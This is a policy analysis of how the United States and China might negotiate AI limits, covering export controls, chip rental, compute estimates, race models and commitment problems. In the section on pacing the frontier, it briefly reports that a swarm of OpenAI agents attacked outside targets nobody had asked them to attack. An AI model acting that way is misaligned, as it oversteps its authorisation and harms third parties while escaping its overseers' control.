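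Under his plan, both governments would review powerful models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would allow open-weight versions of dangerous ones. Other countries could have AI if they accepted the same rule. He argues that they would have little choice because none has a complete AI industry of its own. His model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian nuclear power to countries that promised not to build bombs. The United States and China would go on competing, restrained mainly by deterrence.

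China would give up more under the release rule, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. But Washington might grant relief in exchange for something China was about to do anyway. The head of one Chinese AI company told Mallaby that it might not be able to keep its models open for much longer. Mallaby replies that Beijing could restrict such models at home and still let companies export them, since the damage would fall mainly on Western networks. If he is right, Washington should grant relief only for a ban that covers exports.

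### Pressure until Beijing asks for limits

McGuire led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he sees three ways to make Beijing negotiate seriously. Washington could loosen the controls and hope for good faith, tighten them, or wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. He thinks only tightening the controls is responsible.

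The United States would first stop Chinese companies from buying, renting or smuggling American chips, and from using American tools to make their own. He expects this to widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own AI in return for even modest limits on America's. He also expects China to keep such a deal, because superior American AI would help Washington detect and punish cheating.

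The last step is the weak point, because Washington would have to start limiting its AI just when its lead was largest and it had the least need to bargain. McGuire doesn't say how large the lead should be before Washington stops widening it and negotiates. He told Mallaby that keeping the largest possible lead should be "the enduring US policy", which gives Beijing little reason to expect Washington ever to negotiate limits.

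Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want a longer American lead, partly for leverage in negotiations. But while extending the lead, they would also develop ways to verify an agreement and prepare the diplomacy for one. This preparation makes the promise of a later deal more believable, because a government that never meant to negotiate would not need to fund inspection technology.

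### Access in exchange for regulation

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, and the countries that profited most would share the benefits with the rest. Together they would keep chips, large-scale cloud computing and high-risk models away from non-members. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its access.

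In exchange for restraint, members would receive technology for as long as they complied. O'Keefe worries that a country could collect chips and models and then leave. Some of the benefits he lists, such as cash or subsidised use of models that run elsewhere, carry less of that risk because the club could stop providing them.

The plan takes its name from Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call that a discouraging precedent, because some of the technology and trained people ended up in nuclear weapons programmes. The objection is serious for exported chips but weaker for access to models hosted abroad. A rival can still copy some of a hosted model's abilities through **distillation**, which means training its own model on the hosted model's answers.

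O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join, but says that if China built its own chip industry, its absence would seriously weaken the club. But China would gain most from joining while it still needs foreign chips, which is when the club has the least need to admit it. China also has its own plans for such institutions, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

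### A slower pace on both sides

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for the companies themselves to slow down, for two reasons. AI is increasingly helping to build its own successors, and in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

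His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including some way to verify it.

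Anthropic has committed to the first step without waiting for others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes American legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent AI from completely taking over the development of its successors. He would pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

American companies could therefore slow down before China had promised anything. But Amodei wants to preserve the American lead, and his condition, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, is that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. Export controls have a different purpose here than in McGuire's plan. They would hold China back while American companies took more time, so if Washington traded them away, there would be less time for safety work.

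Anthropic has a commercial interest in this. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that cheaper Chinese models threaten to take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI. This interest doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but Chinese officials will notice that a company asking for restraint also wants its competitors to have fewer chips.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject a deal that would put China permanently in second place, because they think China would never sign it. They want Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, in which Washington would give up throttling in exchange for both sides slowing down.

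A treaty could also cap the compute that developers may use to train a model, but who benefits would depend on the form of the cap. Suppose American companies train their largest models with 100 units of compute and Chinese companies use 20. A common ceiling of 100 would immediately prevent American companies from using more, while Chinese companies could increase their compute fivefold and catch up. If the treaty instead let each side increase its compute by at most 50 per cent a year, Chinese companies would stay at a fifth of the American level for as long as both sides used their full allowance. China should therefore prefer the ceiling, and the United States should prefer the limit on annual growth.

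Either version would require inspections. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay by the American student Charlie Andrade, suggests outside audits of training runs above a set amount of compute. It counts perhaps two dozen organisations at the frontier in the two countries, few enough for officials to deal with each one directly, which would be far easier than policing tens of thousands of exporters. However, officials would not know to audit a secret laboratory.

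### Denial or talks without limits

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, cloud access, software and expertise while developing their own AI as quickly as possible. Their proposal includes no exchange, and China would make no promises.

They consider AI impossible to inspect, since the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. (They say that Claude largely wrote the part of their paper with this argument.) The argument is good against limits on how people use a model but weaker against limits on training, which takes large numbers of chips in one place. Their own policy would require Washington to track chips already abroad. If it could do that, it could probably also estimate how many chips China had, though it would still need China's consent to see how they were being used.

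The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* accepts crisis channels and voluntary norms but opposes any enforceable limit on American AI. The institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, relies on two precedents. Japan left the Washington naval treaty system in 1934 and built warships without restriction, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

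The second case is much stronger. The convention had no inspections, so Soviet cheating could stay hidden for years. Japan gave open notice that it was leaving, and by then the United States had not built all the ships the naval treaties allowed, so the limits were not the only thing holding it back. Both cases are reasons for good inspections and for keeping the ability to build again, but they don't show that two rivals can safely manage nothing more than talks.

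### What Beijing would be buying

| Proposal | United States gives | China gives | Capability limit on the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models, with relief if needed | review before release, looser chip controls | review before release, no dangerous open models | no |
| Maximum pressure | modest limits, later | larger limits, later | yes, once its lead has grown |
| Chips for Peace | safety rules for its companies, shared benefits | the same safety rules, if admitted | only if the rules stop a model's development |
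| Pacing the frontier | speed limits on its companies | matching restraint, if it agrees | yes |
| Mutual slowdown under threat of throttling | a slowdown, and no throttling | a slowdown | yes |
| Talks without limits | information | information | no |
| Denial and speed | nothing | nothing | no |

If the United States accepts no capability limit, China needs another reason to sign. Mallaby's deal would give China chips and a privileged position as one of two countries deciding who else could have advanced AI. McGuire pointed out to Mallaby that China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. It joined as one of the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which sets some precedent for China accepting rules that preserve its own status.

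Chips for Peace would offer China access to technology under rules written largely by the United States and its allies. That might attract a country with no chip industry, but it is a poor offer for China, which is building its own. Talks that set no limits on AI capabilities would give Beijing earlier warning of accidents, which is useful but would not justify any concessions.

Under McGuire's plan, Beijing would make concessions to reduce a danger that Washington had deliberately increased. This resembles the bargain of 1972, when Moscow accepted limits on missiles partly to stop American missile defences. But that year's ABM Treaty stopped the defences almost completely, whereas McGuire speaks only of modest constraints on American AI. To accept the deal, Beijing would have to find American AI very threatening and believe that modest constraints would make it much less so.

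### Whether pressure or relief should come first

McGuire and Mallaby would both open talks with the export controls in place, but they disagree about whether Washington should tighten the controls in the meantime and whether it should ever trade them away. McGuire wants the controls kept out of the talks altogether, while Mallaby told The Wire China that Washington should not treat them as non-negotiable.

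McGuire mainly argues that a country accepts limits only when it expects to lose without them. If China thinks it can catch up, accepting a limit would mean giving up that chance. Equal access to chips would give China even less reason to stop, because it would then be well placed to race.

Goldstein and Salib reply that China will not sign away its chance of catching up. Both claims can be true, because a country that is losing has good reason to want limits on the leader but will still refuse limits that make its defeat permanent. Pressure is therefore more likely to work if the deal lets the follower catch up in some respect. SALT I did this in launchers, where the Soviet Union was already ahead when it signed. McGuire's preferred deal would instead constrain China more than the United States.

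Chinese strategists' beliefs make pressure riskier. According to McGuire, leading military strategists in China describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and say that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He concludes that China will not negotiate in good faith until it is further behind. But strategists who blame those concessions for the Soviet decline might well refuse to make any when China is weak, and more pressure could reinforce their view.

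Chinese opinion is also more varied than this suggests. Wu, the arms control scholar in Beijing, drew a more favourable lesson from the same Cold War record. Mallaby told The Wire China that he had about 30 conversations in eight days in China and found that people raised AI safety without prompting. His translator warned him that this was a conversation among the elite, and that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except going faster. McGuire's evidence comes from military writers and Mallaby's from companies and universities, and neither man can say what Xi would accept.

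Dodge and Hochberg say that China strongly wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat while the United States obeys. McGuire thinks that China will refuse real limits. Oddly, these opposite accounts lead to the same policy of denial, and offering China a deal with strong inspections would be one way to find out which is right. On cheating, Mallaby answered in The Wire China that Washington had reached agreements with the Soviet Union under Khrushchev, who was hardly trustworthy. That shows only that distrust need not prevent a deal, and whether the deal holds still depends on inspection.

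Opponents of pressure also say that China responds by learning to do without American goods. According to China Focus, Biden's controls strengthened Chinese officials' resolve not to rely on any other power in sectors critical to national security. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that Chinese laboratories have adapted to the chip shortage. DeepSeek, for instance, managed memory more efficiently and trained on synthetic data. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told Mallaby that a data centre can make up for weaker chips by combining more of them.

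McGuire answered that combining chips only helps a company that can make enough of them, and that Huawei can't. He thinks the controls become harsher over time because each generation of models needs more compute than the last. China's goal of self-sufficiency also predates the controls, as its Made in China 2025 plan, announced in 2015, set targets for it. Relief has not restored China's interest in American chips, as Beijing's resistance to the H200 showed.

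China would probably seek independence under either policy, which strengthens the case for bargaining soon, because relief will lose its value as Chinese chips improve. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose a bargain, cite estimates that Western control over the key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. Taken literally, a five-year half-life means three-quarters of the leverage will be gone in ten years, and their policy includes no plan for what would follow.

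Pressure also invites retaliation. China Focus applies a framework by the political scientist William Norris, in which economic pressure works only if the target needs the trade more than the country applying the pressure does, cannot buy the goods elsewhere, and faces a demand small enough to grant. China can cut off rare earths, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that American data centres also rely on many Chinese components. McGuire does not discuss minerals, which is a serious gap in a plan for maximum pressure. In his favour, Beijing's mild response to the remote-access rule suggests it may tolerate more tightening than its statements imply.

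As Norris's last condition helps to show, pressure might persuade China to stop its companies from exporting the most dangerous open-weight models. Beijing would lose some influence abroad but would not have to limit its own AI programme. Pressure is much less likely to make China accept lasting inferiority in a technology that its leaders consider vital.

McGuire thinks China would make even this smaller concession without receiving chips, because no government wants terrorists to have AI that helps them make biological weapons. He told Mallaby that the United States had quietly cooperated with Moscow on locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, when the two were rivals in almost everything else. The comparison is only partly fair, because a lock on a warhead requires its owner to give up almost nothing, whereas a ban on open-weight models would make Chinese companies change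 how they reach customers abroad.

One argument against relief is that the controls have already damaged Washington's relations with Beijing, and lifting them now would not make Beijing forget. Mallaby called the controls an "act of aggression" in The Wire China, and said they could not help a dialogue. Hostile language may also damage trust. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to a Singapore newspaper, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". Relief would probably restore some trust, but less if it looks temporary, as it may to Chinese companies after Washington's reversals over the H20.

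Washington could limit the risk by starting with relief it can withdraw. McGuire told Mallaby that there had once been a case for letting Chinese developers use American cloud services, because the United States could switch them off. He thinks AI has since become too capable for that. Still, rented compute would suit a first exchange better than exported chips. Washington could license a fixed amount for as long as Chinese companies kept their most dangerous models closed. The companies would keep any models they had trained before access ended, so the amount would have to be small enough for Washington to accept that loss.

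## Whether easing restrictions steadies the race or changes its speed

Renting chips to Chinese companies is one form of relief. Any form would help those companies grow faster, but it is less obvious that relief would give either country a reason to stop. A hypothetical example with simple numbers separates the two effects.

Suppose country A has 100 units of compute and country B has 20. A's compute doubles every year. B's grows by 50% a year if the restrictions on it stay in place and doubles every year if they are eased. Suppose also that 640 units are enough to train a model that nobody can reliably control.

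| | Denial | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| A's compute after three years | 800 | 800 |
| B's compute after three years | 67.5 | 160 |
| Ratio of A to B after three years | about 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| A reaches 640 | after 2.7 years | after 2.7 years |
| B reaches 640 | after 8.5 years | after 5 years |

Relief brings B to the dangerous level three and a half years sooner and has no effect on A. Denying relief lengthens the period in which only A can build dangerous models from 2.3 years to 5.9, but it doesn't delay the first such model, because A builds it. The extra time is valuable if A spends it on safety, but the arrangement doesn't make A do so.

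Now suppose both countries accept a ceiling of 200 units. A reaches it after one year and stops. With relief, B reaches it after 3.3 years and stops too. While the ceiling holds, neither country reaches 640, whether or not A eases its restrictions. The stability in this example comes entirely from the ceiling, and relief matters only if B won't accept the ceiling without it.

### Changing the assumptions

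Denial may push B to build its own chip industry. Suppose B's new factories take four years, and its compute then grows by a factor of 2.5 a year instead of 1.5. B reaches 640 after six years, so denial delays it by one year rather than three and a half. After about nine years, B has more compute than relief would have given it.

Capability also depends on how efficiently researchers use compute. If researchers everywhere halve the compute needed for a given result each year, A reaches the equivalent of 640 units after 1.3 years. B gets there after 3.2 years under denial and 2.5 with relief, a difference of only eight months. The ceiling also does little in this case, since holding compute at 200 units delays A by about four months and B not at all. To stay effective, the ceiling would have to fall by half every year, and A would have to start switching off chips within six months.

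B might also copy A. If B can always match the capabilities A had seven months earlier, B reaches the dangerous level after 3.3 years with or without relief. A's speed then determines B's, and the chip restrictions mainly affect how widely B can use its models.

### The gap in months

Most recent estimates put China six to nine months behind the frontier. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of benchmarks in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. On an index that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Dan Wang, who writes on Chinese technology, gives six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports three to six months.

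Some published figures make the gap look much smaller. According to The Next Web (2026), Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in March 2026. That figure compares scores on Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. A 39-point lead is usually taken to mean that people prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. The percentage gap means very little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink it to 1.6 per cent without changing any votes. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 per cent that October and called it the lowest on record. That conflicts with Stanford's lower figure from March unless the two used different measures.

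The gap may be starting to widen. On 27 November 2026, eight days after the American rule on remote access took effect, Ahmed (2026) forecast in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. A lag of that size would still be within the range of earlier measurements.

### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 per cent to more than 12 per cent, mostly because researchers count different things. They usually express compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same arithmetic.

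Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest share. It divides known chip sales among owners and finds that Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a later estimate, based on customs records and Chinese production data, that about 10 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States.

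The newsletter ChinaTalk includes rented chips as well. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than an eighth of the world total, from four sources:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
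| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

The legal purchases are the firmest of these figures because the sellers publish accounts. For smuggling in 2025 and for rented chips, the author assigned each uncertain input a range, repeatedly drew random values and took the middle result. The smuggling estimate is fragile. It rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single alleged plot to sell China $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's own median for all smuggling through 2025 is higher, at 660,000. A second ChinaTalk article started from the compute that China's models would need and reached nearly the same total of 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but with ranges this wide it could be luck.

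Estimates of the American advantage in compute vary for similar reasons. Wang puts it at about seven to one, which matches the customs data. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives nine to one, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives 16 to one. Counting only the chips Chinese companies own lawfully produces roughly the highest of these ratios, since five American companies hold over 70 per cent of the world's compute and all Chinese companies together hold about 5 per cent.

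### Why so much compute buys so short a lead

According to Epoch AI, the compute sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months. If both countries' stocks doubled at that rate and capability followed compute, a ratio of seven to one would put China

9 × log₂ 7 ≈ 25 months

behind. The measured gap is about a third of that, so the assumption that capability tracks compute fails badly.

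Copying explains part of the difference. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls it "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind others to avoid the wind. Chinese developers train on American models' answers (distillation), buy the same training exercises and adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

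The scale of the copying makes these estimates plausible. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected over 180 million messages from its models in five months. It says new measures have cut this collection by 90 to 99 per cent but may not work for long. In a published experiment, training a small DeepSeek model on 800,000 examples from a stronger one raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

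American compute is also spread among rival companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. A single model depends on how much compute one project can gather, so a Chinese effort that pooled its chips could do better than one would expect from the national totals. Comparisons between particular companies still favour the Americans. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

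The size of the gap therefore depends partly on what the leader does. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from American technology. If American laboratories slowed down, the second part would slow too. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies holding back each new model for an extra six months. Their Chinese rivals then lose about six months of fresh material to copy, and the gap between the two sides' best models may change very little.

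But compute could become more important. Parrack argues that as AI systems do more of the research, a country with more chips can run more of these systems and more experiments at once. If so, the seven-month gap understates what Washington would give up by selling chips now.

### What relief or tighter controls might change

China's own chips would not close the gap soon. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as much low-precision arithmetic as Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, and expects the ratio between the companies' leading chips to reach about 17.5 in 2027. Huawei will also make fewer chips, an estimated 1.5 million in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's combined output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

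In his testimony to a Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) cites a lower estimate by the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei's production at only 1 to 2 per cent of America's, partly because it compares Huawei with the whole American industry. Comparing chips by their specifications overstates Nvidia's lead in some respects. According to Epoch AI, the two companies' chips may be level on memory speed per dollar, which matters for answering users' questions. But Nvidia's software is far better, so Huawei probably gets less out of its chips than their specifications suggest.

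Large sales of H200s to China would substantially increase its compute. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, projected that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million would slightly more than double the total compute that ChinaTalk estimates China has. In the invented example, doubling B's initial stock while keeping growth at 1.5 times a year brings the dangerous level forward by 1.7 years.

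The American licence conditions would have limited this somewhat, since they capped exports to China at half the quantity sold to American customers, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026). Brookings supported the sales because it thought AI progress had levelled off, in which case strict controls would deprive American companies of a market and protect little. The argument was reasonable given its premise, but the premise looked much weaker less than two months later, when Anthropic announced Mythos.

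Forecasts of the effect of tighter controls are less well supported. McGuire's is 18 to 24 months, and Anthropic claims that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Neither forecast comes with a model others could check, and Anthropic has a commercial stake in the answer. ChinaTalk's 13 to 14 months is a useful comparison because it comes from removing the copying, which chip controls alone would not do.

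It is harder to settle whether export controls speed up China's own chip industry. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in a year, while H200 sales stalled. The controls helped create demand for Huawei's chips, but so did Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H200. But FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) points out that Beijing has funded chip factories on a large scale since 2014. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls.

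The two positions partly concern different goods. Restrictions on finished chips send customers to Chinese manufacturers, while restrictions on chipmaking tools and memory keep those manufacturers from serving them well. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Easing chip restrictions would therefore add to China's stock of compute, while easing tool restrictions would make that stock grow faster. In the example, A loses twice as much time if B's growth rises to A's rate as it does if B's stock doubles once.

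Partly easing chip restrictions may not weaken China's incentive to replace American suppliers. Rhodium Group observed that when Washington allows sales of better chips only as Huawei improves, China can force Washington to allow more by supporting Huawei. It expected Chinese developers to keep buying from both Huawei and American suppliers.

### What race models find about a narrower gap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known model of what happens to safety when rivals are close. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. More safety makes a team slower. The fastest team wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the team's hostility towards the rival.

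Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. That is worth doing when *s* − Δ is more than *s*(1 − *e*), the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore afford no more safety than

*s* = Δ / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 and hostility of 0.8, safety is 0.5. Halve the lead and it falls to 0.25, which makes a disaster three times as likely as a safe outcome.

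This is the clearest theoretical case against relief, but it depends on the strong assumptions that one team wins everything, safety always reduces speed at the same rate, and the follower knows how far behind it is. In the model, each team's ability is also independent of the other's, whereas Chinese developers gain part of theirs by following American ones. Safety in the formula depends on both hostility and the lead, so if relief halved both, safety would return to 0.5.

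Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, give more attention to the follower's temptation to cut corners, which may make a wide gap dangerous too. In the following example, the follower's choice depends on how much it fears losing. Suppose it wins 5 per cent of the time if it is careful and 30 per cent if it is reckless, but half of its reckless victories end in disaster. It values a safe victory at 10 and a disaster at 0. If it considers the leader's victory as bad as a disaster, being careful is worth 0.5 and being reckless 1.5, so it chooses to be reckless. If it values the leader's victory at 6, being careful is worth 6.2 and being reckless 5.7, so it chooses to be careful.

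Information about rivals' abilities has mixed effects. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams took more risks when they knew more about each other's abilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, examines the question more closely. Much depends on what the rivals learn, since two countries that discover they are level have a reason to hurry, while a leader that discovers it is far ahead can slow down.

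In practice the leader may not relax. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from their policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". The models assume that a leader converts its advantage into safety because safety is the only other use they include. A government can also use its lead to gain market share or military power, or to extend the lead.

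On this evidence, easing restrictions alone would probably make the leader less careful. It could make the follower more careful if the follower had been taking risks because it feared exclusion. None of the models shows that a larger American lead would by itself make the American programme safer.

### Promises when power is shifting

To trade relief from restrictions for a ceiling on capabilities, two states have to believe each other's promises. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explained why a rising state struggles to make believable promises. It may sincerely offer to be moderate later, but nobody can hold it to the offer once it is stronger. A declining state that foresees this may prefer a fight now to a worse bargain later. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalised the result, showing that bargaining breaks down when power shifts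 so far and so quickly that the stronger side's future gains exceed everything the two could share by staying at peace.

Relief itself shifts bargaining power toward the state that receives it. Suppose a deal has A lift its restrictions today and B accept the 200-unit ceiling in three years. By then, B would have 160 units instead of 67.5, so it would need A's chips less and could ask for better terms. A knows this at the start and refuses the deal. A ceiling that begins on the same day as the relief requires much less trust.

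Fearon later studied bargains over things that affect future bargaining power, such as strategic territory. If the stakes come in small pieces, a side can concede its whole position bit by bit, because no single loss is large enough to make a fight worthwhile. Chips fit this description, since each shipment looks harmless and A may notice only after several years that it has sold its advantage.

A has a commitment problem too. As the stronger party, it can restore its restrictions at any time, as Washington did to Iran in 2018. A could also leave the ceiling, and B would have little reason to feel safe under it if denial continued. B would have only 30 units when A stopped at 200. A could then reach 640 in 20 months, whereas B would need seven and a half years to answer.

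*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) explains why pressure works worst against the states that governments most want to pressure. States that expect further disputes worry about how a concession today will affect the next one. This makes a government quick to sanction an adversary, but it also makes the adversary slow to yield, because yielding would weaken it in the next dispute and give it a reputation for giving way. Allies expect fewer disputes and concede more. South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium under American pressure in 1976, while North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 after decades of sanctions.

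Drezner's argument gives reason to doubt that China would accept a limit on itself alone in exchange for relief. It applies less to a limit that also binds the United States, since that would not necessarily leave China weaker in the next dispute. The argument would also explain why Beijing might, as FDD expects, accept relief and give nothing back whenever Washington offers it without a firm condition.

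### Delay in the nuclear case

Suppliers of nuclear technology have denied it to some states since the 1970s, and their record gives some idea of how long denial works. In *Frustration and Delay*, Lisa Langdon Koch (2019) found that export controls slowed nuclear weapons programmes even when they did not stop them. States that could not buy what they needed had to build it themselves or choose less efficient methods, which took time and led to failures. The delay could be decisive if a government lost interest or changed before the programme succeeded.

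R. Scott Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, was much more doubtful. He studied the history of gas centrifuges in twenty countries and concluded that many states could build a simple early design without much foreign help. Controls on advanced parts could not stop a country willing to use that older design. He thought governments should pay more attention to why states want the bomb.

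Koch and Kemp can both be right, since a control may delay a programme for years and still fail. Which of them is the better guide to AI depends on what counts as success. A country that wants a bomb needs only a fixed amount of enriched uranium, which slow centrifuges will eventually produce. If AI likewise becomes dangerous at a fixed amount of compute, Huawei's weaker chips are like those centrifuges, and B eventually gets to 640. But a country that wants to lead in AI must keep up with a moving frontier, which it cannot do with an old design. Advanced chips are also much harder to copy than a basic centrifuge, and Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

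Delay also allowed time for inspections and diplomacy to enforce a promise that most of these states had already made in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas China has made no promise about compute.

### Chips sold and chips rented

Suppose A sells B 20 units that work for five years, and B breaks the deal after one. B still has the chips for the remaining four years. If A had rented B the same 20 units, A could have ended the service that day. A bill that Feith supports would require makers to build security measures into advanced chips so that Washington could detect diversion. Knowing where a chip had gone would help catch smugglers, but it would not get the chip back.

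The loss shrinks over time, though. A's compute in the example grows eightfold in three years, so chips equal to a fifth of its stock on delivery equal only a fortieth of it by then. A sale hurts most in the first year or two, and those years may matter most if AI is advancing as fast as many of its developers think.

Renting has another limit besides letting B keep the models it trains. A must know who the tenants are, and at present it mostly doesn't. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese customers, and none would say. The November 2026 rule on remote access requires data centres to find out more about their customers, so a measure that Beijing resents could also provide the records a rental agreement would need.

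According to the same article, Chinese companies probably can't use chips abroad for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel. This seems wrong, because the heavy data traffic during training is between chips inside the data centre, so the distance to China matters little. A reader commented on the article that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were the more likely obstacle.

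Rented compute appeals to A because A can cut it off overnight. For the same reason, B will offer less in exchange for it and will keep building its own industry in the meantime. FDD notes that even after Washington allowed the H20 in 2025, Chinese state guidance and media treated access to American chips as temporary. Still, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies already got more compute from rented chips than from any other source, so they evidently find renting useful despite the risk.

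### When relief could steady the race

Relief is most likely to steady the race when it is traded for a ceiling. In the example, it could also make the ceiling safer. Once relief has let B reach 200 units, either country would need about 20 months to reach 640, and each could respond if it caught the other early. Without relief, B would be unable to respond for years. In return for the ceiling, A has to give up its lead, which it will do only if it fears a dangerous model more than it values being ahead. Inspectors would have to detect a breach well within those 20 months, and improvements in AI methods would shorten that time every year.

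Instalments would help with the problem of trust if they are rentals rather than sales. Suppose A agrees to sell B 40 units in four yearly shipments for as long as B observes the ceiling. B stands to lose 30 units if it cheats after the first shipment, ten after the third and nothing after the fourth, so its incentive to comply runs out just when it is strongest. If A rents B 40 units instead, B stands to lose all 40 at any time. Renting also answers part of Fearon's worry about small concessions, because A can stop the service without having permanently given away its position.

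A would have to resist cutting off B's compute over other disputes. If it did so over tariffs or Taiwan, B would learn that observing the ceiling did not protect its access, and would have less reason to comply. The relief would be worth more to B under a rule that reimposed restrictions automatically, like the snapback in the Iran agreement, but only for breaches of the ceiling.

Finally, relief could reduce the fear of exclusion, though its form matters more than its amount. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, selling chips to a rival reduces the leader's advantage whether or not it reduces hostility. Sharing the results of AI, such as medicines or the use of finished models, could reduce hostility while leaving most of the advantage in place. Sharing the use of models is riskier than sharing medicines or other finished products, because a rival can train its own models on their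 outputs, a practice called distillation. Washington could promise China a share in such products without selling it any chips, but Beijing would have to believe that the United States would keep the promise even when far ahead in AI.
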